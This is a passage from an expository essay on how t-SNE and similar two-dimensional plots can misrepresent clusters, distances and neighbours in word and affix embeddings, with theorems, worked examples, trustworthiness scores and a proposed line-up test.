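This definition of a cluster is very loose. If 50 points are all equally far apart, every $p_{ij}$ is 1/2,450, which is above the threshold of 1/2,500, so any five of the points qualify as a cluster. Linderman and Steinerberger acknowledge that the definition admits sets of points that are clearly not clusters. In those cases the bound is much larger than the square in which the dots start, so it gives no information.

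The theorem also leaves open whether two clusters can contract to the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely from a random start but did not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, supplied the missing proof by tracking the centre of each cluster. The centres start slightly apart by chance, and they move so slowly that each cluster shrinks to a clump before any two centres can meet. Arora, Hu and Kothari call the result a full visualization, meaning that any two dots in a cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside it.

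Their assumptions are about distances. For a typical squared distance $b$ within clusters, they require

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\ge\frac{b}{1+\gamma}\ \text{ within a cluster},\qquad \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\ge(1+\gamma\log n)\,b\ \text{ between clusters}.$$

Each point must also have at least 51% of its own cluster within a squared distance of $b$. The number $\gamma$ describes how uneven the distances inside a cluster are. When those distances are nearly equal, $\gamma$ can be tiny, and a tiny gap between clusters is enough.

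For round clouds of points in many dimensions, the gap can be small compared with the clouds themselves. If a cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ directions, the squared distance between two of its points is about $2d$, give or take about $\sqrt{8d}$. If the points are in different clouds, the squared distance between the centres is added to this, and it has to exceed the fluctuation to be noticeable. A distance between centres on the order of $d^{1/4}$ is therefore enough, apart from logarithmic factors, even though each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, the distance between centres would be on the order of 10, and the radius of each cloud about 100.

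Plots of affixes have too few points for this theorem. It requires the number of clusters, $k$, to be much smaller than $n^{1/5}$, so five groups would need far more than 3,125 points. It also requires $\alpha$ to be much larger than $k^2\sqrt n\log n$ and much smaller than $n$. For two groups among 50 affixes, $\alpha$ would have to be much larger than 111 and much smaller than 50, which is impossible. Groups in such a plot can still be real, but the proof doesn't cover them. Arora and colleagues also remark that the sensible perplexity is roughly the expected cluster size. For four negation prefixes that would be about 4, below the usual range of 5 to 50.

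Both theorems describe the plot at the end of the early rounds, but people look at the finished plot. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, found the two significantly different in numerical examples. The clusters were tighter at the early stage and spread out again later, and Li and Mossel suggest that some separation could be lost along the way.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

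The weakness in the converse comes from the formula for the neighbour probabilities. Suppose that every squared distance between two different points grows by the same amount $C$. Then

$$\frac{e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}.$$

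The factor containing $C$ appears in every term and cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for any given $\sigma_i$. The search for the requested perplexity therefore ends at the same $\sigma_i$. The rest of the program uses only these probabilities, so the same starting layout leads to the same plot. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also has no effect, since $\sigma_i$ scales in proportion.

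Adding the same constant to every squared distance can make a group much weaker. The silhouette score, a common measure of group strength, compares a point's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose two groups of 25 points have a squared distance of 1 between members of the same group and 4 between members of different groups. The distances are 1 and 2, so the silhouette is 0.5. Adding 96 to every squared distance makes the distances about 9.85 and 10, and the silhouette falls to about 0.015.

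| | Before | After adding 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 97 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 100 |
| Silhouette | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Weight of a group member relative to an outsider, at perplexity 29 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Cosine within a group, if the groups are at right angles | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| t-SNE plot | two clear groups | the same two groups |

Moving each point $\sqrt{48}\approx 6.9$ units along a new axis of its own produces these distances. Any two points then differ by 6.9 on each of two new axes, which adds 48 + 48 = 96 to their squared distance. For a group of affixes, each new axis represents whatever is peculiar to one affix. If all the vectors have the same length, the cosine between any two is the share of each vector's squared length that comes from what the group has in common. The plot would look the same whether that share was 75% or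 3%.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data with a given grouping, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is a second data set whose silhouette is that fraction of the original's and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A possible plot is any layout at which the forces on the dots balance. They also show that a plot with a perfect silhouette of 1 can be the best possible plot for data of any silhouette between 0 and 1. Therefore, no choice of settings or number of runs makes it possible to recover the strength of a group from the plot.

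They tested this on a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers for each cell. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed new coordinates from the result. The t-SNE plots of the original cells and these "impostor" cells are hard to tell apart, but tables of the distances show much less distinct groups among the impostors. UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, does not have this exact invariance, but it still produced similar pictures for both sets, with the groups in different positions.

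The favourable theorems also still apply after the constant is added. Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters through $p_{ij}$, which does not change. In the worked example, the conditions of Arora and colleagues hold with $\gamma = 3/\log n$ before the addition and $\gamma = 3/(97\log n)$ after it. Their rule for the width, $\sigma_i^2=\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\min_j\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$, gives $3/(4\log n)$ both times. In these theorems, "well-separated" means that the separation is large compared with the unevenness of the distances, and a group with a silhouette of 0.015 can qualify.

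### What the invariance preserves

Adding the same number to every squared distance does not change their order. If dis- is the nearest neighbour of un- before the addition, it still is afterwards, and the other neighbours also keep their ranks. Bergam and colleagues stress that the real and impostor cells have the same neighbour order. The invariance therefore gives no reason to doubt a plot as evidence of which affixes are neighbours, but it does rule out conclusions about how much closer they are than other affixes. In the worked example, a classifier that gave each point the label of its nearest neighbour would label every point correctly in both data sets.

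It can even be an advantage. Suppose each vector consists of a meaningful part $x_i$ and noise $e_i$ spread over many dimensions. Then

$$\lVert (x_i+e_i)-(x_j+e_j)\rVert^2\approx\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\lVert e_i\rVert^2+\lVert e_j\rVert^2,$$

because independent noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other and to the meaningful part. If all the noise vectors have about the same length, the last two terms add nearly the same constant to every pair, and t-SNE removes it. Bergam and colleagues plotted samples from two clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more and more uniform as the number of dimensions grew, while the plots kept the same two groups. They mention noise filtering as a possible benefit of the invariance, citing earlier work on the subject.

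Whether this is a benefit for affixes depends on the question. A linguist who asks if the model has any trace of negation would want the plot to show it, even at a 3% share. But the same plot would mislead someone who wants to know whether negation is an important part of what the model has learned about un-, because the other 97% includes the stems that un- attaches to, the topics of the texts and much else that the model needs to predict words.

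With real vectors, a group can also be too faint for the plot to show. The construction with private axes needs up to $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ points, so 100 dimensions are enough for as many as 101 affixes, but training is unlikely to produce such a regular arrangement. The cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.1. Among 59 unrelated affixes, the one most similar to un- would have a cosine with it of about 0.23 by chance. The plot would therefore not show negation prefixes with a mutual cosine of 0.03 as a group. At 0.4 they would probably stand out almost as clearly as at 0.75.

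By this rough estimate, a tight group of four in a plot of 100-dimensional vectors suggests cosines of at least a few tenths. This minimum is lower in 300 dimensions, where chance cosines are about 0.06, and higher if the vectors use only some of their dimensions. Larger groups can appear with a weaker preference, because each member has more chances of landing near another member.

Many people first use PCA to reduce their vectors to a few dozen principal components, then run t-SNE on those. The PCA step discards some of the private directions and breaks the exact invariance. Bergam and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points from two clouds in 100 dimensions, and could still produce a series of data sets with similar plots and very different silhouettes.

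### Data with almost equal distances

The squared distances in any data set can be scaled down and then increased by a constant until they are nearly equal, without changing the data set's possible t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues conclude that for any two plots t-SNE could produce from $n$ points, however different, there are two data sets that have these as possible plots and whose squared distances agree to within 1%, or any smaller margin. In one demonstration, they started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and made very small, deliberately chosen changes to the distances. The resulting plots ranged from structureless to strikingly organised.

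Li and Mossel prove that if all the distances between data points are equal, the best possible t-SNE plot puts every dot in the same place. Equal distances make all the $p_{ij}$ equal, and putting every dot in one place makes all the $q_{ij}$ equal too, so the mismatch between them is zero. Any other perfect plot would need all its dots at equal distances, which is possible on a page for at most three dots. The same thing happens with any data set of $n$ points if the perplexity is at least $n-1$, because the bandwidth search then gives every other point an equal weight. Li and Mossel extend the result to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant, and show that the best plot squeezes almost all of the dots into a tiny region.

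The difference arises because the extension assumes a fixed width $\sigma$ for every point, whereas ordinary t-SNE adjusts the width to match the perplexity. Suppose the squared distances in the example of 2 × 25 points are 1 within groups and 1.01 between them. With $\sigma=1$, a group member gets only $e^{0.005}\approx1.005$ times the weight of an outsider, so the group is almost indistinguishable. With a perplexity of 29, the search narrows $\sigma$ to about 0.04, and a member gets about 20 times the weight of an outsider. Matching the perplexity thus magnifies small differences in distance until about the requested number of neighbours have substantial weight.

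The differences a t-SNE plot shows may come from grammar or from chance. If un- and dis- are only slightly closer to each other than to -ness, the plot may depend on details of the training run unrelated to English. A second model trained from a different random start would have slightly different distances, and if the vectors were close to equidistant, its plot could look entirely different. A group that reappears in several such models is therefore better evidence of grammatical structure than a group that is tight in one.

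### Points in the middle and points far away

Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single point can hide two clusters in a t-SNE plot. They drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clouds. They then added one point at the average of the others and ran t-SNE again. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

This happens because, in high dimensions, two points from a round cloud are nearly at right angles as seen from its centre, so the squared distance between them is about twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. A point at the centre is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It receives probability that would otherwise go to members of the same cluster, and its share grows as the perplexity falls. At a perplexity of 1, all of the probability goes to the nearest neighbour.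 For this case, Bergam and colleagues prove that a data set with no clusters and one with a silhouette of 0.42 have exactly the same possible plots once the central point is added to each.

Added points can also blur the clusters in real text data. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They added 220 points, each placed between the centre of a large group and the average of ten random articles. This roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot.

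Morpheme vectors could contain central points without anyone adding them. Botha and Blunsom's penalty on vector size keeps rarely used vectors short, and a segment that Morfessor wrongly split off in a few words might have a vector close to zero. If the other vectors have length 1 and are roughly at right angles, their squared distances from one another are about 2, but their squared distances from the short vector are only about 1. Nobody has reported whether this happened in the English plot, but such a point could hide real groups of affixes. Scaling all vectors to the same length before plotting would remove the risk from short vectors.

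Outliers, points that lie very far from all the others, cause the reverse problem. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the remaining points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than 1). In a t-SNE plot of many points, this number cannot exceed about 3.27, no matter how extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2. When they plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

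The bound follows from the way t-SNE computes neighbours. Each point distributes a total probability of 1 over the others, however far away they are. t-SNE then averages the two directions and divides by $n$, so the $p_{ij}$ of an outlier add up to at least $1/(2n)$, half of what an average point has. The outlier's dot is therefore always attracted to some of the others. As it moves away in the plot, its $q_{ij}$ shrink towards zero and the repulsion weakens until the attraction brings it back.

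In the plot of English morphemes, an affix whose vector resembles nothing else would still end up beside some group, probably at its edge, and a reader might count it as a member. The distance between inter- and the group of super-, multi- and intra- doesn't show how unusual inter- is. In the full space, inter- may be an extreme outlier or only slightly closer to some other affixes than to that group.

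### Continuous data in separate pieces

The invariance makes faint groups look strong. A t-SNE plot can also show separate groups where the data are continuous. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, reproduced a well-known case with 2,000 evenly spaced points on a straight line. At a perplexity of 5, t-SNE twisted the line and broke it into many pieces, in different places for different starting layouts. They also plotted a square grid of 400 points from nine random starts. In two of the nine plots, the grid was twisted into two well-separated parts, and all nine had smaller breaks.

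The program's loss does not reliably identify the better picture. Without a constant term, the loss was −5.482 for the line with a random start and −5.476 with a PCA start. Lower is better, so someone who kept the run with the lowest loss would have chosen the random start, though the PCA start preserved the line better. Haridas and Murray also computed the loss of the original straight line, drawn without any optimisation, and got a much worse −1.123.

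The last comparison puts the straight line at a disadvantage because the line they drew was very short, so its dots repelled one another strongly. If the line is stretched until neighbouring dots are one unit apart, each dot has a total similarity to the others of about $2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac15+\tfrac1{10}+\cdots\right)\approx2.15$, and the repulsion term is $\log(2.15/2000)\approx-6.8$. The attraction term, an average of $\log(1+\text{distance}^2)$ over the few nearest neighbours, is about 1.1. The total is about −5.7, lower than for either broken layout. The intact line therefore scores better under the formula, but the program got stuck in a worse arrangement before reaching it. Linderman and Steinerberger did recover a line from a random start by using a much larger $\alpha$ in the early rounds.

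Haridas and Murray offer a partial explanation of why t-SNE can get stuck in so many layouts. For data that look the same from every direction, such as a round cloud, they show that t-SNE has infinitely many stationary layouts that differ by more than a rotation or reflection. Some of these have false clusters. The result depends on two conjectures that they have not yet proved, and real word vectors are not perfectly symmetric, so it only indicates how complicated the problem is.

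Affixes may well vary along continuous scales. Linguists often describe the difference between inflection and derivation as a matter of degree, and affixes also vary smoothly in how common they are. A t-SNE plot could split such a scale into two or three separate groups, and a reader trying to name each group would probably find a name that seemed to fit.

### Neighbours that do not fit on a page

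The problems so far are specific to t-SNE. Others affect every two-dimensional plot, because two dimensions cannot always preserve the neighbour relations of high-dimensional data. Suppose one affix is close to six others, none of which are close to one another. This is easy to arrange in the full space but impossible on a page. The six would have to lie inside a circle around the first affix, with a radius equal to the distance that counts as close, and be more than one radius apart from each other. Any two of them would then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and only five directions that far apart fit into 360 degrees. The plot therefore has to separate real neighbours or bring together affixes that are not neighbours.

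*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies how common such conflicts are. It represents data as a network in which links join neighbours. A drawing preserves the network if all linked pairs are closer than a single cut-off distance and all unlinked pairs are at least that far apart. In ordinary Euclidean space, nearly all networks of $n$ points need at least $n/15-1/4$ dimensions for this, which is more than six for 100 points. Allowing some overlap between linked and unlinked distances, or using unusual kinds of space, reduces the requirement, but it still grows with the logarithm of $n$.

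"Nearly all networks" refers to networks in which a coin toss decides each link, so a typical point is linked to about half of the others. Nearest-neighbour lists produce much sparser networks. For networks in which every point has the same small number of links, Snoeck and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which grows only slightly more slowly than the logarithm of $n$. With 10,000 points and ten links each, the bound is about 1.5 dimensions, which does not rule out a two-dimensional plot. The general result therefore concerns very large data sets, and the argument with six neighbours is more useful for a plot of a few dozen affixes.

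Snoeck and colleagues find that clusters in the data do not remove the difficulty, since most networks with pronounced clusters still need a number of dimensions that grows with $\log n$. This is consistent with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which covers whether whole clusters stay apart, not which points are neighbors within them. A plot can correctly show the negation prefixes as a group, but the distances within the group, or which other group lies next to it, may mean nothing.

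It is still an open question in general how much of the neighbour structure a two-dimensional plot can approximately preserve. For a particular set of affixes, however, a short program can list each affix's nearest neighbours in the full space and count how many are still its nearest neighbours in the plot.

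## Tests of plots and of the people who read them

### Data with a known answer

The theorems about t-SNE cover idealised data, so it helps to run the program on data whose structure is known. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) samples 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seems to contain many distinct clusters, all of them false. At a perplexity of 30, the points are spread almost evenly, which represents the data fairly because points in such a cloud are all roughly the same distance apart.

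The false clusters arise because every point has a nearest neighbour, even in pure noise. Suppose the distances between $n$ points are independent random numbers, and a program links each point only to its nearest neighbour, as t-SNE in effect does at a perplexity of 1. Each linked group then contains exactly one pair of points that are each other's nearest neighbours. A given pair has this property if the distance between them is the smallest of the $2n-3$ distances that involve either point, so the expected number of groups is

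$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2n-3}\approx\frac n4 .$$

Sixty affixes with random vectors would form about 15 groups averaging four members, the size of the negation group in Botha and Blunsom's plot. This comparison is rough, since real distances are not independent and most people use a higher perplexity. But by the rule of thumb of Arora and colleagues, a group of four calls for a perplexity of about 4, which is close to the range in which noise forms clumps.

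Wattenberg and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them in a t-SNE plot reflect the original data. When one of two clusters was ten times as spread out as the other, t-SNE drew them at about the same size. They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this spacing well at a perplexity of 50, but with 200 points in each cluster, no perplexity they tried showed it well. A reader of an affix plot therefore can't tell whether the negation prefixes are a tighter group than the person nouns.

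Repeating a t-SNE run exposes some errors. For points along a knotted loop, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave two intact circles and three loops with breaks in them. Five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave the same plot apart from rotation and reflection. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), Kobak and Linderman showed that UMAP, like t-SNE, loses the large-scale arrangement of the data when it starts from random positions.

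t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE is not optimized to reveal clusters in data*, give five examples, ranging from 58,000 to 11 million points. They sorted the table of neighbour probabilities $p_{ij}$ by cluster and found that the high values were concentrated within clusters, so the information was present in t-SNE's own input. The plots nevertheless showed no major clusters. Three looked like a single diamond made of many small groups, one like a ball and one like a hairball.

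On the three smallest data sets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, several shapes for the tail of $q_{ij}$, and two other optimisation programs, but none of these changes helped. The other programs mostly reached a lower loss without producing a better picture. Stochastic Cluster Embedding, a different projection method, showed the clusters clearly, though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than the fragmented ones. The fault in these cases is therefore in the t-SNE loss function, not in the search for its minimum. Yang and colleagues also checked the conditions of the theorems by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues, and found violations in every data set they examined.

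t-SNE is more likely to split up a real cluster in a plot of a whole vocabulary than in a plot of affixes. At a perplexity of 30, each of 58,000 points has only about 0.05% of the data as its effective neighbors, so little holds a cluster of thousands together. In a plot of 50,000 words, the plural nouns might split into hundreds of small groups by topic, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the vectors contain no information about grammatical number. In a plot of 60 affixes, the more likely problem is that small groups merge.

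### Specious or useful

Biologists who measure gene activity in single cells routinely publish t-SNE and UMAP plots, and they have argued about them more than linguists have. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, consider the plots counter-productive even for exploration. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space and in the plot, and computed the Jaccard distance between the lists, which is one minus the ratio of shared neighbours to distinct cells across both lists. The average was consistently above 0.7, and a cell at 0.7 keeps only about 14 of its 30 neighbours in the plot.

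The plots also distorted larger features. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, and the rankings in the plots had correlations of at most 0.4 with those in the full space. They also picked out small sets of cells in which every pair was equally far apart. That distance was small in some sets and large in others, but both kinds of set were scattered in the same way in the UMAP plot.

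In one of their examples, they merged two data sets on pancreas cells by two different methods. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the full space, but in the UMAP plots one seemed to mix the two data sets well and the other seemed to keep them apart. Plots of affixes from two embedding models could differ just as much even when the vectors are about equally good.

For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving what it could of the data. The elephant plots scored as well as t-SNE and UMAP plots, or better, on preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type.

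Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure distances, which t-SNE does not try to preserve. They added four other measures. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, more than 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62% in the elephant and in a PCA plot. More than 15% of the neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP plots were also neighbours in the full space, compared with less than 5% for the elephant and PCA, though no method reached 40%.

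The two sides agree more about the measurements than their titles suggest. If a cell keeps 15% to 40% of its neighbours, its Jaccard distance is between about 0.92 and 0.75, which fits Chari and Pachter's averages. Most cells lose most of their original neighbours, and the replacements are usually cells of the same type. Whether that is good enough depends on the question. A biologist looking for cell types may not care which cells end up side by side.

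This defence does not carry over easily to affixes. A cell type can have thousands of members, so there are plenty of suitable replacements for lost neighbours, but there are only a handful of negation prefixes besides un-. If the plot separates un- from two of them, there may be no group left. However, Chari and Pachter found that plots of smaller data sets generally lost fewer neighbours, so a plot of 60 affixes may well do better than a plot of 20,000 cells.

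The cell types that Lause and colleagues used came from clustering the same data, which could favour plots that show clusters. They therefore repeated the analysis on simulated cells with known types, and the ranking of the methods did not change. Grammatical labels for affixes avoid this problem because they come from outside the vectors. Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the full space, and took this as a sign that distances in many dimensions are a poor guide. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can produce the same well-separated plot from data with strong or faint groups, so a high silhouette score in a plot can't show whether t-SNE has removed noise or exaggerated the groups.

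Both papers advise against calculating anything from the two-dimensional positions, but they disagree about whether the plots are a good source of ideas. Lause and colleagues endorse using them this way, provided that researchers check every idea in the full space.

### Recommended practice

de Bodt and colleagues take the same position in their review, which grew out of a seminar in 2024. Kobak is an author of both papers, so the review is not a neutral verdict. It does give the criticism a fair amount of space, and its 20 recommendations would rule out many of the uses that Chari and Pachter object to. Several of them bear on plots of affixes.

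| Recommendation | Application to a plot of affixes |
|---|---|
| Colour the dots by information that the projection did not use | Colour by grammatical function, then again by the number of words with each affix |
| Try several methods and settings, and report them | List all perplexities and starting layouts, and publish the extra plots |
| If the plot matters to the argument, report how many neighbours it preserves | Give the figure for each affix as well as the average |
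| Do no further analysis on the two-dimensional positions | Measure the distances between affixes in the full space |
| Test every hypothesis independently | Check the negation group with new affixes or new vectors |

The advice on colour is the easiest to follow and possibly the most useful. A plot coloured by grammatical function may show a neat group of negation prefixes. If colouring the same plot by frequency shows that the group consists of all the common prefixes, frequency is a competing explanation to investigate.

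The fourth recommendation applies to Belkin and Goldsmith's test of suffixes, which used distances in the two-dimensional plot. They could have measured distances over more coordinates, which would have made the result depend less on the choice of axes.

De Bodt and colleagues also recommend removing the numbers from the axes of a t-SNE plot, because readers may use them to measure distances, and drawing both axes to the same scale. Stretching a plot to fill a wide column can make one round group look like two.

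### How researchers use the plots

Published warnings seem to have had little effect. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers published since t-SNE appeared in 2008, all on software for exploring data visually. t-SNE was used in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. About 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection method, and nearly all left out the settings.

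To identify misuse, Jeon and colleagues sorted what people do with such plots into seven tasks. From earlier experiments, they concluded that t-SNE and UMAP suit three of them: finding a point's neighbours, finding outliers and finding clusters. The other four are judging the distance between points, the distance between clusters, the density of a cluster, and how well separated the known classes are. They consider PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, more suitable for these four. They classify a paper as misusing a method if it applies the method to an unsuitable task.

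By this standard, about half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were misuse. UMAP had the highest rate of the four methods, and t-SNE had the most cases in total. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out papers from before 2016, the year Wattenberg and colleagues published their guide. They caution that the problem may be more widespread than these figures suggest, because specialists in visualisation should know better than most.

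The definition is rough. It ignores perplexity and everything else about how a plot was made, and two coders working separately agreed only moderately at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The verdict on outliers is also doubtful. It rests on a study in which people found outliers most accurately with t-SNE and UMAP, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is. The two findings are compatible, since noticing a dot between two clusters is different from judging how far away it belongs.

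The seven tasks show which readings of the English morpheme plot are safer. t-SNE suits claims about clusters, such as "the negation prefixes form a group." A PCA plot or a calculation in the full space would be better for claims about class separation, such as "singular and plural person nouns are apart," or about distance, such as "inter- is some way from super-."

Jeon and colleagues then interviewed 12 practitioners, half from visual analytics and half from fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive picture with well-separated groups, and four practitioners said they did this without understanding what the settings do. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would question anything less familiar. Others had followed a supervisor's advice, copied the papers in their field or asked ChatGPT.

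Choosing among settings in this way can easily produce a false group. Suppose each plot has a 5% chance of showing a particular false group, and a researcher makes 20 plots with different settings and keeps the best. If the plots were independent, the chance that at least one showed the group would be $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. Plots of the same vectors are far from independent, so the true chance is lower, but still above 5%.

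The eight experts all agreed that misuse persists, which is unsurprising because Jeon and colleagues recruited people who had written papers on the problem. Five blamed the convenience of well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, which makes the alternatives look like hard work. Two suspected that people like pictures with clear clusters. De Bodt and colleagues cite experimental support for this, but add that novices tend to prefer pictures with gradual structure, while experts adjust their preference to the data.

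### Scoring a plot against the full space

Before anyone interprets a plot, a researcher can check it by making it many times. Four perplexities and five random starts give 20 plots, and a program can count the plots in which each pair of affixes are close neighbours. If un- and dis- are neighbours in 19 of the 20, the result does not depend on one particular perplexity or starting layout. The starting layouts have to differ, and changing the random seed has almost no effect when the program starts from the principal components.

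All 20 plots come from the same vectors, though, so their agreement is no substitute for training the embedding again.

The other check is to compare each affix's neighbours in the plot with its neighbours in the full space. The simplest score is the share of the $k$ nearest neighbours that the plot preserves, but it treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Trustworthiness and continuity, two widely used scores, take the size of the error into account. Let $U_k(i)$ be the false neighbours of point $i$, meaning the points that are among its $k$ nearest in the plot but not in the full space, and let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the full space. For $k$ below $n/2$, trustworthiness is

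$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

The fraction in front scales the sum so that the worst possible plot scores 0. Continuity has the same formula with the plot and the full space swapped, so it counts the true neighbours that the plot has moved away. False clusters lower trustworthiness, and missed clusters lower continuity.

For example, six affixes might lie along a line in the full space. A faulty plot might leave five of them in place but move dis- from position 3 to position 8.5.

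| Affix | Position in full space | Position in plot | Two nearest in full space | Two nearest in plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| un- | 0 | 0 | in-, dis- | in-, dis- |
| in- | 1 | 1 | un-, dis- | un-, dis- |
| dis- | 3 | 8.5 | in-, un- | -ness, -ment |
| -ness | 10 | 10 | -ment, -ity | dis-, -ment |
| -ment | 12 | 12 | -ity, -ness | -ity, -ness |
| -ity | 13 | 13 | -ment, -ness | -ment, -ness |

The plot preserves 9 of the 12 neighbours, or 75%. For trustworthiness, dis- has two false neighbours, -ness and -ment, which are its third and fourth nearest in the full space and add 1 and 2 to the sum. The suffix -ness has one, dis-, which is its third nearest in the full space and adds 1. The largest possible sum for six points and $k=2$ is 30, so the trustworthiness is $1-4/30\approx0.87$. For continuity, in- and un- drop to fourth and fifth place for dis- in the plot, and -ity drops to third place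 for -ness. These add 2, 3 and 1, so the continuity is $1-6/30=0.80$.

These scores look respectable, but a reader of the plot would wrongly conclude that dis- belongs with the noun suffixes. Averaging hides this error because nearly all the other affixes are in the right place. For dis- alone, the trustworthiness is 0.4 and the continuity is 0, so it makes sense to compute the scores separately for each affix and mark the unreliable dots in the plot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes scDEED, a tool that flags doubtful plots of cells and helps to choose the settings for t-SNE and UMAP.

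The scores also need a baseline. In a random plot of 60 affixes, each would keep about 10/59, or 17%, of its ten nearest neighbours, and the trustworthiness would be about 0.53, not 0. The best possible score is usually unknown, and De Bodt and colleagues give this as a reason why such scores are better for comparing plots than for deciding whether one is good enough.

### The line-up test

A plot with high scores is faithful to the vectors, but a reader's interpretation of it may still be no better than a lucky guess. Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (2009), and Wickham, Cook and colleagues brought it to a wider audience in *Graphical inference for infovis* (2010). The test works like a police line-up. A program makes 19 plots from shuffled data and places the real plot among them at random.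 Someone who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that stands out. If the real data have no pattern that the shuffled data lack, the chance of picking the real plot is 1 in 20.

The test suits t-SNE because the same program produces all 20 plots. If a low perplexity creates clumps in random data, the clumps also appear in the 19 decoys, so they do not make the real plot stand out.

What the test can show depends on what is shuffled. Shuffling the values in each dimension separately across the affixes destroys all relationships between the dimensions, so a correct pick shows only that the vectors have some structure. Shuffling only the grammatical labels tests whether the labels fit the layout, which is closer to what a linguist wants to know.

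A line-up for affix groups could run as follows. Before anyone makes a plot, a linguist assigns every affix that occurs in at least 20 words to a category from a reference grammar or to "other". A program scales the vectors to length 1, makes one t-SNE plot with settings fixed in advance, and then makes 19 copies with the categories' colours shuffled among the dots. Each of ten observers sees the original plot among a different set of 19 shuffled copies and looks for the panel in which dots of the same colour are most clearly together.

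Five correct picks out of ten is a sensible threshold for passing. If the observers were independent, three or more correct picks would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But they all judge the same real plot, so if its colours are tidy by luck, everyone is likely to notice. In the extreme case where all observers have exactly the same taste, the probability by chance is about 7% for three or more correct picks and about 4% for five or more. All ten would pick the real plot only if it beat all 190 shuffles, which has a probability of 1 in 191.

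A second version tests the kind of reading that produced the groups in the English morpheme plot. Each dot has its affix printed beside it, and in the 19 decoys the program shuffles the affixes among the dots. A linguist circles and names the groups in all 20 panels without knowing which one is real. The number of groups named in the decoys directly measures how many plausible groups arise by chance, which the earlier calculation with 60 random prefixes could only estimate. If the linguist names five groups in the real panel and four or five in a typical decoy, the plot has added very little. Botha and Blunsom named their groups with the real affixes in view, and the Malay study coloured its plot with the real prefixes, so neither offers this comparison.

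Passing the test would not show that grammar is the cause, because shuffling the labels also separates them from spelling and frequency. A group of affixes with similar letters could pass just as easily. A plot can also fail even when the vectors contain a regularity, because some regularities don't appear in any plot, as with the German particle verbs. Where a number can measure how well the labels fit, a computer can replace the observers and compare the real labels with thousands of shuffles in the full space, without a plot.

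## Measuring grammatical structure in the full space

The simplest check without a plot is to look at each word's nearest neighbours in the full space and count how many share its label. The result is the neighbour purity:

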